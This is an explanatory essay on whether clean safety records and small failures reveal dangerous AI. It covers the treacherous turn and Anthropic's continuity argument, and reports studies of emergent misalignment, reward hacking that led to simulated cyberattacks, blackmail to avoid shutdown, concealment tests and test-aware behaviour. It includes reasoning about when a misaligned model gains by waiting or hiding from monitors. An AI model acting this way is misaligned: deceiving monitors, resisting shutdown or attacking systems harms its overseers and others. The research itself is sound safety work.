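Suppose an observer thinks a system has a 60% chance of being safe, a 35% chance of being faulty in the ordinary way and a 5% chance of being dangerous and concealing its failures. A safe system would have a 95% chance of a clean record, allowing for false alarms, and an ordinary faulty system would have a 5% chance. A concealing system behaves like a safe one under observation, so its chance of a clean record is also 95%.

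| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of a clean record | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 0.95 | 0.5700 | 90% |
| Ordinarily faulty | 35% | 0.05 | 0.0175 | 3% |
| Concealing | 5% | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 7.5% |

The products add up to 0.635, the overall chance of a clean record. Dividing each product by this total gives the last column.

The clean record lowers the chance that the system is dangerous, through either ordinary faults or concealment, from 40% to about 10%. It nearly rules out ordinary faults, but a safe system is still 12 times as likely as a concealing one, as it was before. Concealment therefore accounts for almost three-quarters of the remaining danger, compared with an eighth before.

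Collecting more clean records of this kind would not lower the probability of concealment. That probability would rise slightly, from 7.5% towards 7.7%, as the remaining chance of an ordinary fault disappears. To distinguish a safe system from a concealing one, the observer needs evidence that the two would produce at different rates.

The result depends heavily on the prior probabilities, and the 5% in this example is arbitrary. If the observer had started with a 0.1% chance of concealment, a clean record would have raised it to only about 0.15%. Bayes' rule shows that a clean record can't remove a suspicion the observer already has good reason to hold, but it gives no reason to suspect a system of hiding its failures in the first place.

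People who conceal failures usually do so deliberately, but the calculation requires only that failures be less likely under observation, which can happen by accident. If a pump overheats only at night, when no inspector is on site, its fault will survive every round of repairs. Because repairs remove only the faults that inspectors find, the remaining faults can look deliberately hidden.

Whether AI systems conceal failures is an empirical question, and the answer may change as they become more capable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when developers optimize a model against an imperfect score. It did not consider deliberate manipulation of the score because the models involved were not powerful enough for it, and it warned that its findings might not hold once models became capable of it.

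### Why past frequencies mislead about attackers

Security analysts have worked on this problem for longer than AI developers have, because burglars and terrorists, unlike storms, respond to defences. An engineer who estimates the chance of disaster from near misses, as nuclear regulators do, assumes that the remaining safeguards will fail at their usual rates. But an attacker may wait until those safeguards have already failed, which would make the estimate too low.

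Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared the best way to divide a limited budget between sites under the two kinds of risk. Defenders should concentrate on the sites where spending has the greatest effect when the risk comes from chance, but spread the budget when they face a strategic opponent, to reduce the damage the opponent could do at the most vulnerable site.

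Suppose a company has three warehouses, where a fire would do £100,000, £90,000 and £80,000 of damage. Exactly one fire will occur. If lightning starts it, the warehouses' chances of burning are 50%, 30% and 20%, based on past records. If an arsonist starts it, he will choose the warehouse where the damage would be greatest. The company can afford sprinklers that reduce the possible damage by £30,000 in total, divided among the warehouses however it likes.

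| How the company divides the £30,000 reduction | Average damage from lightning | Damage from an arsonist |
|---|---|---|
| No sprinklers | £93,000 | £100,000 |
| All at the first warehouse | £78,000 | £90,000 |
| £20,000 at the first, £10,000 at the second | £80,000 | £80,000 |
| In proportion to possible damage | £82,700 | £88,900 |

The lightning records show that the first warehouse needs the most protection against lightning. If the company follows them, the arsonist goes to the second warehouse. A proportional division, which Golany and colleagues say is common in practice, is not the best choice against either hazard.

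Past attack frequencies also depend on past defences. A list of break-ins shows which doors burglars chose when the old locks were in place. If the owner uses the list to decide which door gets a better lock, the new lock makes the list a less accurate guide to future break-ins. *Acts of Nature and Potential Acts of Terrorists* makes a similar point about water systems. Managers who plan for floods can assume the future will roughly resemble the past, but each act of terrorism is unique.

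Some American agencies have set priorities for defence against terrorism by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attack would succeed) and consequence (the damage it would do). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that this formula ignores correlations between the three. Suppose a guard is absent on half of all nights, and an attempted break-in succeeds 90% of the time when the guard is away and 10% of the time otherwise. The average vulnerability is 50%, so the formula predicts that five of ten attempts will succeed. If the burglar comes only when the guard is away, nine of the ten will succeed.

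Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that an estimate can become wrong because an attacker learns of it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail, so he chooses the third. The attacks that the experts considered most likely now have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might copy whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, and then even a random ranking would prove correct.

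Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and a 60% chance at port B. A successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defenders can protect one port heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000.

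A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose port B, where an attack has a 60% chance of success, over port A, where it has a 30% chance. On that prediction, heavy protection at B saves 540,000 lives on average and light protection at both ports saves 480,000. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work, and attacks A if it wouldn't. Heavy protection at B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but light protection at both ports now saves 576,000. Defenders who relied on the conventional analysis would choose the worse option, even though their estimates of the chances of success were correct, because they ignored what the attacker could learn.

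Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who waits until conditions are good enough. Suppose the chance of success changes randomly each day, with any value from 0 to 100% equally likely. An attacker who accepts any chance above 50% waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. One who holds out for 99% waits 100 days on average and almost always succeeds. The more dangerous attacker leaves a longer quiet period, which would look like an improvement in a monthly count of incidents.

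Defenders can still analyse a hazard that adapts. Cox recommends two-level models, in which defenders predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then choose the defence for which that response does the least harm. To do this, they need to know something about what the attacker wants and can do. If they don't, Brown and Cox suggest considering all the probabilities consistent with what they do know and choosing the defence that limits the worst expected loss.

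### Why concealment is hard to keep up

It is difficult for a hazard to hide so perfectly that incident records are useless against it, because it has to recognise when somebody is watching. A driver who knows where the speed cameras are can slow down for each one. If the police move the cameras every night, the driver has to slow down almost everywhere and is no longer dangerous.

If a concealing system occasionally slips, a run of clean months can also become strong evidence of safety. In the earlier example, a concealing system was as likely as a safe one to have a clean record. Suppose instead that it slips more often, so its chance of a clean month is 0.80, compared with 0.95 for a safe system. After ten clean months, a safe system is about 67 times as likely as a concealing one, up from 12 times, and the probability of concealment has fallen to about 1.5%. This calculation assumes that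 each month's slips are independent and that the people in charge recognise them. If the system learns from each slip, later months will be less informative.

Attackers also leave traces because they need information. Burglars try door handles, and thieves often test a stolen card with a small purchase before making a large one. These tests are precursor events, so a bank that investigates a strange £1 payment is successfully using near-miss logic against an intelligent opponent.

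An attacker's research can even reduce the danger. If the attacker in the ports example can find out in advance whether each of the two attacks would work, there is a 28% chance that he learns neither would and gives up. Brown and Cox conclude that defenders can sometimes benefit from revealing how strong their defences are. Ordinary safety engineering has no equivalent of this deterrence, because a pipe corrodes the same way whether or not it has a backup valve.

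An attacker's traces remain useful only while he needs to leave them or doesn't know that they give him away. If thieves discover that the bank blocks every card after a £1 payment, some will test cards with £3 instead, and the count of £1 payments will fall even though theft hasn't. The bank would do better to use each suspicious payment to find out how the thieves got the card details, because closing that source would stop the thefts whatever amount they used as a test.

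## Would a dangerous AI system fail in small ways first?

A dangerous AI system would probably fail in small ways first if it began to pursue harmful goals before it could hide them. Researchers disagree about whether that order is likely. The evidence from models released up to early 2026 favours early, clumsy failures, but it gets weaker as models become better at keeping secrets.

### Bostrom's argument

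In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines AI systems gradually coming to operate cars, trucks and military drones. At first there are occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic. Investigators blame the AI's judgment, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer.

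A research group then builds a much more general AI and tests it in a closed environment, where it behaves better as its intelligence grows. Anyone who still objects has little credibility, because earlier alarms proved false and the trend has been toward greater safety. The researchers release the system, and disaster follows. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. While the AI is weak, it cooperates more as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to pursue its own values even if people object.

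His story contains an argument with four premises:

1. An AI's final goal may differ from the one its developers intended.
2. While people can still shut it down or change it, the AI may achieve more of its goal by cooperating with them.
3. Once they can't, it may achieve more by acting against them.
4. A more capable AI is better at judging which of these situations it is in.

An AI's good behaviour while people can stop it is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when they can't, even if its behaviour has improved with every new version.

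The incident pyramid's common-cause assumption fails here because the small failures and the large one have different causes. The truck crashed because it lacked skill, so more skill prevented crashes. The later disaster requires both a bad goal and great skill, so the improvement that removes the small failures makes the large one possible. But the premises only describe what an AI may do, so the argument shows that a good record is compatible with danger, not that the danger is likely.

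Whether a misaligned model gains by waiting depends partly on how likely its developers are to replace it. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success if it acts now and an 80% chance if it is still in use a year from now and acts then, but there is a 30% chance that its developers will replace it before then. Waiting gives it a 56% chance of success overall, so it waits. If the chance of replacement were 95%, waiting would give it only a 4% chance, so it would do better to act immediately, and would probably fail where people could see it. A company that often replaces its models may therefore be more likely to get a warning.

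That reasoning fails if the model expects its successor to have a similar goal, since it may then accept being replaced. Bostrom suggests that it might even malfunction in an interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who investigate think they have learned something and trust the next system more. This would be worse for an incident programme than having no incident to study, because a careful investigation would lead to the wrong lesson.

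### A turn without earlier deceit

Bostrom warns that a treacherous turn doesn't require the AI to have been deceiving anyone. In one of his examples, an AI's final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, the only way it can do this is to give helpful answers, be pleasant and make money. As the AI becomes more capable, the sponsor becomes happier. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably.

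Until then, the AI sincerely wanted to please the sponsor, so even a perfect lie detector would have found no deception. The Alignment Forum's short reference entry *Treacherous Turn* describes a similar change in how an AI treats people in general. An AI that can't take what it wants by force may prefer to cooperate and trade, because both sides benefit, but it may stop once it has better options.

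If the AI discovers the electrodes while people can still stop it, it may hide the idea until it is stronger, and investigators could find that concealment. If it is already too strong to stop, it can act straight away, and there may be no near misses, however good the reporting system is.

### What driverless cars can show

We can use driverless cars to check the benign half of Bostrom's story, in which smarter driving systems have fewer accidents. The fair way to do this is to compare crashes per mile on similar roads, either between successive versions of the software or between the software and human drivers.

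Such a comparison can be made fairly quickly for minor crashes because they are common, but fatal crashes are much rarer. American drivers have roughly one per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet that covered 100 million miles without a fatal crash could still have a rate as high as three per 100 million miles, because a fleet with that rate would have a 5% chance of going that far without one. The fleet would need to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than human drivers.

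Bostrom expects driverless cars to become safer too, so even a perfect record could not settle the dispute about the treacherous turn. A driving program also has little to gain by waiting to misbehave until it is trusted, since access to more roads doesn't give it new ways to pursue some other aim. Its record is good evidence about its driving, but not necessarily about a general-purpose agent, which may have goals and options that the car lacks.

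### Is it easier to have good values than to fake them?

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has criticized Bostrom's book at length, expects clumsy failures to come first. In a 2015 essay on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website, he proposed the Value Learning Thesis, which concerns a system that people consistently teach human values through real interactions as its intelligence grows from below human level to human level. If the system has little computing power beyond what it needs to satisfy its teachers, Goertzel thinks it will very likely come to act on those values sincerely.

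He argues that pretending to have human values is harder than having them, because the values are complicated and a pretender would have to work out what a sincere system would do while also keeping track of its own aims. He compares this to a web of lies, which soon becomes hard to maintain, and to people who move to a foreign culture and often end up adopting its customs sincerely. *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, his 2016 journal paper, calls the thesis "semi-formalized", and it remains a conjecture.

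Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, named Goertzel's alternative the "sordid stumble", in which an AI with bad values reveals them before it can deceive people about them. Its developers can then reprogram it or shut it down, which makes the stumble the AI equivalent of a useful near miss.

Richard Loosemore, who partly inspired Goertzel's essay, argued that an AI foolish enough to maximize human happiness by putting everyone on a dopamine drip would have failed much simpler tests first. If it knew that the plan contradicted almost everything it had learned about happiness and went ahead anyway, it should have shown the same fault all along. For example, it might have written a sonnet when asked to put a red block on a green one.

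This would be a good objection if the AI generally disregarded instructions, but the AI in Bostrom's example understands what its sponsor wants. In every easy task, pursuing its own goal and following the sponsor's wishes lead to the same action, and they diverge only when the AI has a new option. Training can penalize an AI for writing sonnets when the task is to stack blocks, but it can't easily penalize a preference for electrodes in a system that has never been able to use them. Goertzel shares Loosemore's intuition but says he doesn't fully follow the reasoning.

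Goertzel's argument depends heavily on the system having few resources to spare. A modern language model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, so it must learn a great deal about what people approve of, whether or not it shares their values. Pretending to share them may then take few extra resources. According to the Alignment Forum entry, many tasks reward a system for becoming more capable in general, while relatively few reward it for having exactly the goals a human has. Capability could therefore improve faster than values do.

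Baum and colleagues point out that an AI's success at deception also depends on how hard people try to catch it, so an AI with little skill could succeed if nobody tried hard, and a skilled one could fail under close scrutiny. They place the dispute in a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must combine to cause a catastrophe. In their model, the probability of catastrophe is the product of six probabilities, one of which is the chance that people fail to contain the AI. If early stumbles halved that chance and the other five probabilities stayed the same, the whole risk would also be halved.

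In *Superintelligence*, a review named after Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) concedes that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn in principle. He sees no reason to think one especially likely, and suggests that researchers experiment with AIs less intelligent than people to learn when such turns happen.

### What could count as evidence of safety?

If good behaviour can't show that an AI is safe, it is hard to see what could. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (Danaher, 2015) raises this problem by comparing Bostrom's argument with a debate about God. Some philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God probably doesn't exist, because the world contains terrible suffering that appears to serve no purpose. Sceptical theists reply that people understand too little to judge, and that suffering that seems pointless may be necessary for some greater good that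 only God can see.

Bostrom's critics argue that developers can test an AI many times in a realistic simulation and release it if it behaves well. Bostrom replies that the AI may only seem good because it is following a longer-term plan than the testers can follow. In both debates, one side appeals to a mind far superior to ours to argue that we can't infer how things are from how they seem.

Critics of sceptical theism say its reasoning leads to unacceptable conclusions. A person who finds an injured child in a forest should help, but a consistent sceptical theist must allow that the child's suffering might serve a greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may have a similar problem. If an AI can hide its intelligence as well as its goals, a dangerous one might already exist. He asks whether Google's self-driving car, or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, might be hiding its abilities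 and waiting to act.

Danaher draws two opposite conclusions from this and doesn't choose between them. One is that the suspicion is absurd, like refusing to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow because past sunrises can't prove it. In that case, developers should drop or at least revise it and continue with cautious testing. The other is that people have no idea what a superintelligence could do, so the suspicion is reasonable and they should stop AI research altogether. He wants participants in the debate to say how probable a scenario must be before it should influence decisions.

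His dilemma is most serious if the treacherous turn discredits every kind of evidence, and Bostrom sometimes comes close to saying that it does. According to a passage that Danaher quotes, programmers might secretly monitor an AI's inner workings, but a smart enough AI would realise this and adjust its thinking. This was not a worry for a self-driving car in 2015, because it could not form a long-term plan or predict how its makers would react to one.

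By Bayes' rule, good behaviour is useful evidence that a system is safe if a dangerous system would probably have failed visibly by then. Developers therefore need to know how well a system can conceal dangerous tendencies, and they can try to measure this before any system can conceal them perfectly.

### Anthropic's continuity argument

The AI company Anthropic used this kind of reasoning in its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview. The report rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models. Part of its case for the low rating was that earlier models had shown no sign of coherent misaligned goals, meaning bad goals that a model pursues consistently in different situations.

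Anthropic believes that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the immediate predecessor of Mythos Preview, were unable to hide dangerous coherent goals reliably across a very large number of uses, including high-stakes ones. If any of them had been pursuing such goals, Anthropic would have expected warning signs, and it saw none. It inferred that its way of developing models tends not to produce such goals, at least in models broadly similar to the earlier ones. Since it developed Mythos Preview in a similar way, it concluded that the new model probably lacked them too.

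The number of uses matters because a model hiding a long-term goal has to avoid detection nearly every time. If it gave itself away once in 100,000 conversations, it would slip about 100 times in ten million, and investigators would need to recognise only a few of those slips. Anthropic did see misaligned actions, including attempts to get around restrictions in order to finish a task, but it didn't regard them as signs of a hidden long-term goal.

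Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview than it had in previous reports, because the jump in capabilities from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between earlier releases. It ranked the argument last of three reasons for confidence in its training process, behind its monitoring of training data and its finding that the training tasks didn't reward seeking power.

The report also describes cases the argument might miss. Somebody could deliberately corrupt a new model's training data so that it differed from its predecessors in unexpected ways. A misaligned model might also avoid any risk of being caught, either by doing nothing or by acting only in ways that stay unnoticed for months. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a model no more capable than Opus 4.6 would do this without some intermediate failure that revealed the danger, which is Goertzel's "sordid stumble"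 idea applied to particular models.

Anthropic has some direct evidence of how well its models keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task, earlier models succeeded undetected about 0% of the time when they reasoned at length in writing, compared with about 3.8% for Mythos Preview under the same condition. In another test, an AI investigator tried to extract a password that the model had been told never to reveal. No recent model reliably kept the password secret through a long conversation, and Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6.

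These results support the claim that the models were poor at concealment, but they don't measure how often a model with a hidden goal would be caught. In some of the other 96% of SHADE-Arena attempts, the model may have failed at the task without arousing suspicion. Anthropic also notes that the tests put the secret in the model's instructions, which may make it easier to leak than a goal acquired in training. A model that recognised the tests could also have done badly on purpose, which Anthropic thought unlikely in the password test but could not rule out.

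In separate experiments, Anthropic deliberately created misaligned models, but small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were much less capable than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the newer model.

The continuity argument is a reasonable use of a clean record because it explains why a dangerous model would have failed visibly. But it relies on models lacking an ability that later models may gain, so it is less convincing for the next model than for older ones.

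### Do more capable models fail more coherently?

Both the treacherous turn and the continuity argument are about systems that pursue a goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI failures look like that at all. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

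error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose three programs are each meant to set a thermostat to 20 degrees, and each runs twice.

| Program | Settings chosen | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
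|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 and 23 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | 17 and 23 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | 21 and 25 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Programs A and B have the same total error, but A behaves as if its goal were a warmer room, while B seems to have no consistent goal. Hägele and colleagues used equivalent measures for multiple-choice questions and coding tasks. For the coding tasks, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed.

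The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, which could have explained the result, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

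The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as incoherent as those of smaller models or more so, although the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models' grasp of the goal improved faster than their reliability in reaching it.

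Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, this is fairly good news for incident programmes, because random failures tend to show up when testers repeat a task, and the testers can estimate how often they happen. Averaging several answers also helps. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. But averaging can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a customer's files.

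Consistent errors can grow even as incoherent errors make up a larger share of the total. Suppose a longer task raises the bias part of the error from 5 to 8 and the variance part from 5 to 24. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, but consistent error also grows by 60%. The measure also doesn't account for severity, so it can't show which kind of error would do more harm.

The tasks had known correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the goals set in training matched the intended ones reasonably well. Where the goals don't match, they worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong goal more accurately. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals. The models they tested were also weaker than Mythos Preview.

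Their method can't detect a system that is waiting for an opportunity. If the system answers every test question correctly, there is no error to divide into bias and variance. The results lend some support to Goertzel, because a model that becomes erratic over long tasks should struggle to carry out a long, complicated deception. But a model that behaves well until its situation changes doesn't need a complicated deception, since it can just do its ordinary work, as the cautious model in Anthropic's report would.

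### Which ability comes first

Bostrom and Goertzel agree that a weak AI can't deceive people effectively and that a very powerful one might. According to Baum and colleagues, the two disagree about the stage in between. In Bostrom's account, an AI of intermediate intelligence realises that its values differ from what people want, understands that they would correct it if they knew, and successfully hides the difference. Goertzel expects such an AI to do something people object to before it has learned either that they object or how to hide what it does.

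The dispute is about whether an AI would go through a period of making detectable harmful attempts before it could conceal them, and how long that period would last. Suppose capability could be measured on a single scale, and a misaligned model would start making harmful attempts at 42 and could reliably hide them once it reached 58. A developer that released models at 40, 50 and 60 would have one chance to see a clumsy attempt, at 50, while one that went straight from 40 to 60 would miss it unless it tested partly trained versions along the way. A large jump in capability therefore weakens Anthropic's argument, even if nothing else about the training has changed.

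A model's abilities develop at different rates, so it may be able to hide some things long before others. It might be bad at keeping a password secret but easily avoid mentioning a flaw that nobody asks about. So evidence that a model is still bad at one form of concealment doesn't show that developers would notice every kind of bad goal.

The AI that wants to please its sponsor may not make clumsy attempts first, because it doesn't want to do anything objectionable until it finds a new method. Waiting for small failures would then be useless. Goertzel's proposal to experiment on weaker systems is more promising, because testers can offer such a system the new method in a simulation before it discovers the method itself. If the system has nothing to hide yet, it has no reason to disguise whether it would use the method.

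## Does training against a visible AI failure remove its cause?

Training can remove the cause of a failure, but a lower failure rate doesn't prove that it has. In one experiment, researchers almost eliminated a model's misconduct on a set of tests, but the model behaved no better in a broader audit. Developers have had more success when they first found out why the model failed and then trained it on examples that did not resemble the test.

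This matters for incident programmes only if small and large failures share causes. There is fairly good experimental evidence that they can in AI models.

### A narrow fault that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 requests for Python help paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material. The second comparison is more informative because both sets of examples contained flawed code. The model seems to have learned something closer to a willingness to harm the user than a habit of writing bad code.

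*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct and incorrect answers, then asked each copy 44 questions that might bring out misalignment. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned, but one trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The same training produced both a fairly minor failure (bad car advice) and a serious one (encouraging a robbery).

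Wang and colleagues also looked for a shared cause inside the models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, to find which of 2.1 million features became more active after fine-tuning. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. This is stronger evidence of a common cause than accident researchers can usually get, because Wang and colleagues could manipulate the suspected cause and observe the effect.

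The fault was also easy to repair. After training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment fully.

But the effect was less reliable when the training data were more realistic. Models fine-tuned on human-written answers became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. Reward hacking on real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight.

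Other researchers doubt that there is a single cause. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between each test question and the harmful training examples in the original model's internal representations. After training, closer questions tended to get more malicious answers. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). The paper found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another.

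*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three separately fine-tuned copies of one small model and identifies three internal locations where activity from one copy could partly replace activity from another. The type of misconduct also varies with the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice make harmful recommendations.

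This disagreement affects how much a developer can learn from a small failure. If a single persona causes all the misconduct, bad car advice is a warning about almost anything the model might do. If Li and colleagues are right, it is mainly a warning about situations that the model treats as similar, much as Busch reads Heinrich's theory as a claim about similar accidents. Developers would then have to find out which situations those are, and they may not be the ones that seem similar to the developers.

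### From cheating in training to simulated attacks

These experiments mostly used data that researchers had made harmful on purpose. Reward hacking is a more realistic starting point because models often learn it by accident during reinforcement learning, where training strengthens whatever behavior scores well on a task. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to more serious misconduct.

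*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a larger scale. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 sets of tasks with known loopholes and called the result Hacker-Opus. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised cyberattack in their simulations. Afterwards, it attacked other organisations' simulated systems to steal an answer key and was willing to tamper with its own reward.

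Anthropic tested a version of Opus 4.8 that had been trained to reward hack. The test was a simplified simulation of a real attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The reward-hacking version attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models attacked it in any run. Production models also go through reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

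The results support the common-cause assumption. Hacker-Opus cheated on a coding exercise and broke into another company's computers, apparently both times to satisfy whatever was grading it.

They also show how easily a developer could miss the connection. Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no obvious grader, and the researchers said that ordinary behavioural tests gave very little sign of a problem. The useful warning was the cheating during training. A developer who counted only bad behaviour in ordinary conversations could have found almost none.

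### When the failure rate falls but the cause remains

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), an earlier study led by Anthropic, trained models to misbehave when they saw a hidden trigger and found that standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Later results are mixed. Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment with a few hundred examples, but Hacker-Opus behaved badly only in certain situations even though nobody had planted a trigger.

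Safety training can also fix a fault in one setting but leave it in another. In Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, safety training based on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats, but the misalignment persisted when the model worked as an agent.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to repair a similar fault in Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional dilemmas, the model sometimes chose serious misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers averaged its failure rates on three tests, which gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples and measured the size of each set in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads.

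| Examples used for training | Approximate size | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional examples | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also discusses its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

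Training on thousands of examples of an AI resisting temptation had surprisingly little effect. Examples that also gave reasons worked much better, and enough of them cut misconduct on the tests by about 95%. But the training dilemmas closely resembled the tests, and training on them did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated audit of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

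Training on the advice examples worked just as well on the tests with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and it worked best in the broader audit. In these examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model could not have improved by memorising scenes like those in the tests, so it must have learned something more general.

Kutasov and colleagues also proposed a cause. Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model acted as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like a fictional AI.

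The researchers could test this explanation's predictions. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as expected if the safety training had attached good behaviour to the Claude character. Training on stories about admirable AIs reduced misconduct, although the stories had not been written around blackmail or the other tests. In one version of this experiment, training on such stories and on documents about Claude's intended character cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Even adding descriptions of unused tools to the old chat exercises helped.

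No single result proves the explanation, and the researchers tried many variants of their data, so some of the best scores are probably partly due to luck. Together, the results are still much better evidence about the cause than the fall from 22% to 1%, which could have happened even if the explanation were wrong.

### Good behaviour for the grader's sake

A model may also behave better in tests because it has become better at recognising them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported on training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The models took covert actions much less often after the training, but they sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and this made them less likely to act covertly.

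Suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of tests that it recognises and 20% of tests that it doesn't. If it recognises 10% of tests before training and 90% afterwards, its overall rate of covert action falls from 18.2% to 3.8%, even though its behaviour in each situation hasn't changed. It will still act covertly 20% of the time in real work that it doesn't mistake for a test. These numbers are invented, and the actual training may well have improved the models' behaviour too. To measure that improvement, researchers have to compare behaviour before and after training in cases where the models are equally aware of being tested.

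*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from the same two organisations, studies the related question of how far a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards. Asking the model would be unreliable, so the researchers changed its beliefs and observed its behaviour.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward code style A and that the developer prefers style B, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses style A in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points. A model that sided with the developer would have a negative gap.

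The researchers applied this method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. Whether a late version kept such promises depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. An early version was much less sensitive to that belief.

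To check the method, they tried it on a model that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. That model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

Højmark and colleagues warn that if a reward-seeking model misbehaves, training against the misbehaviour may change only the model's beliefs about what graders reward. They have not shown that this happens, because they did not put the models through safety training and then measure the gap again. Their warning is still a good reason for developers to run that experiment before they treat good test results as evidence that a model's motives are good.

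### Keeping the monitoring separate from the repair

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview describes a routine for fixing the causes of failures without making the evidence unreliable. The routine resembles the way a teacher keeps lessons, practice papers and the final exam separate.

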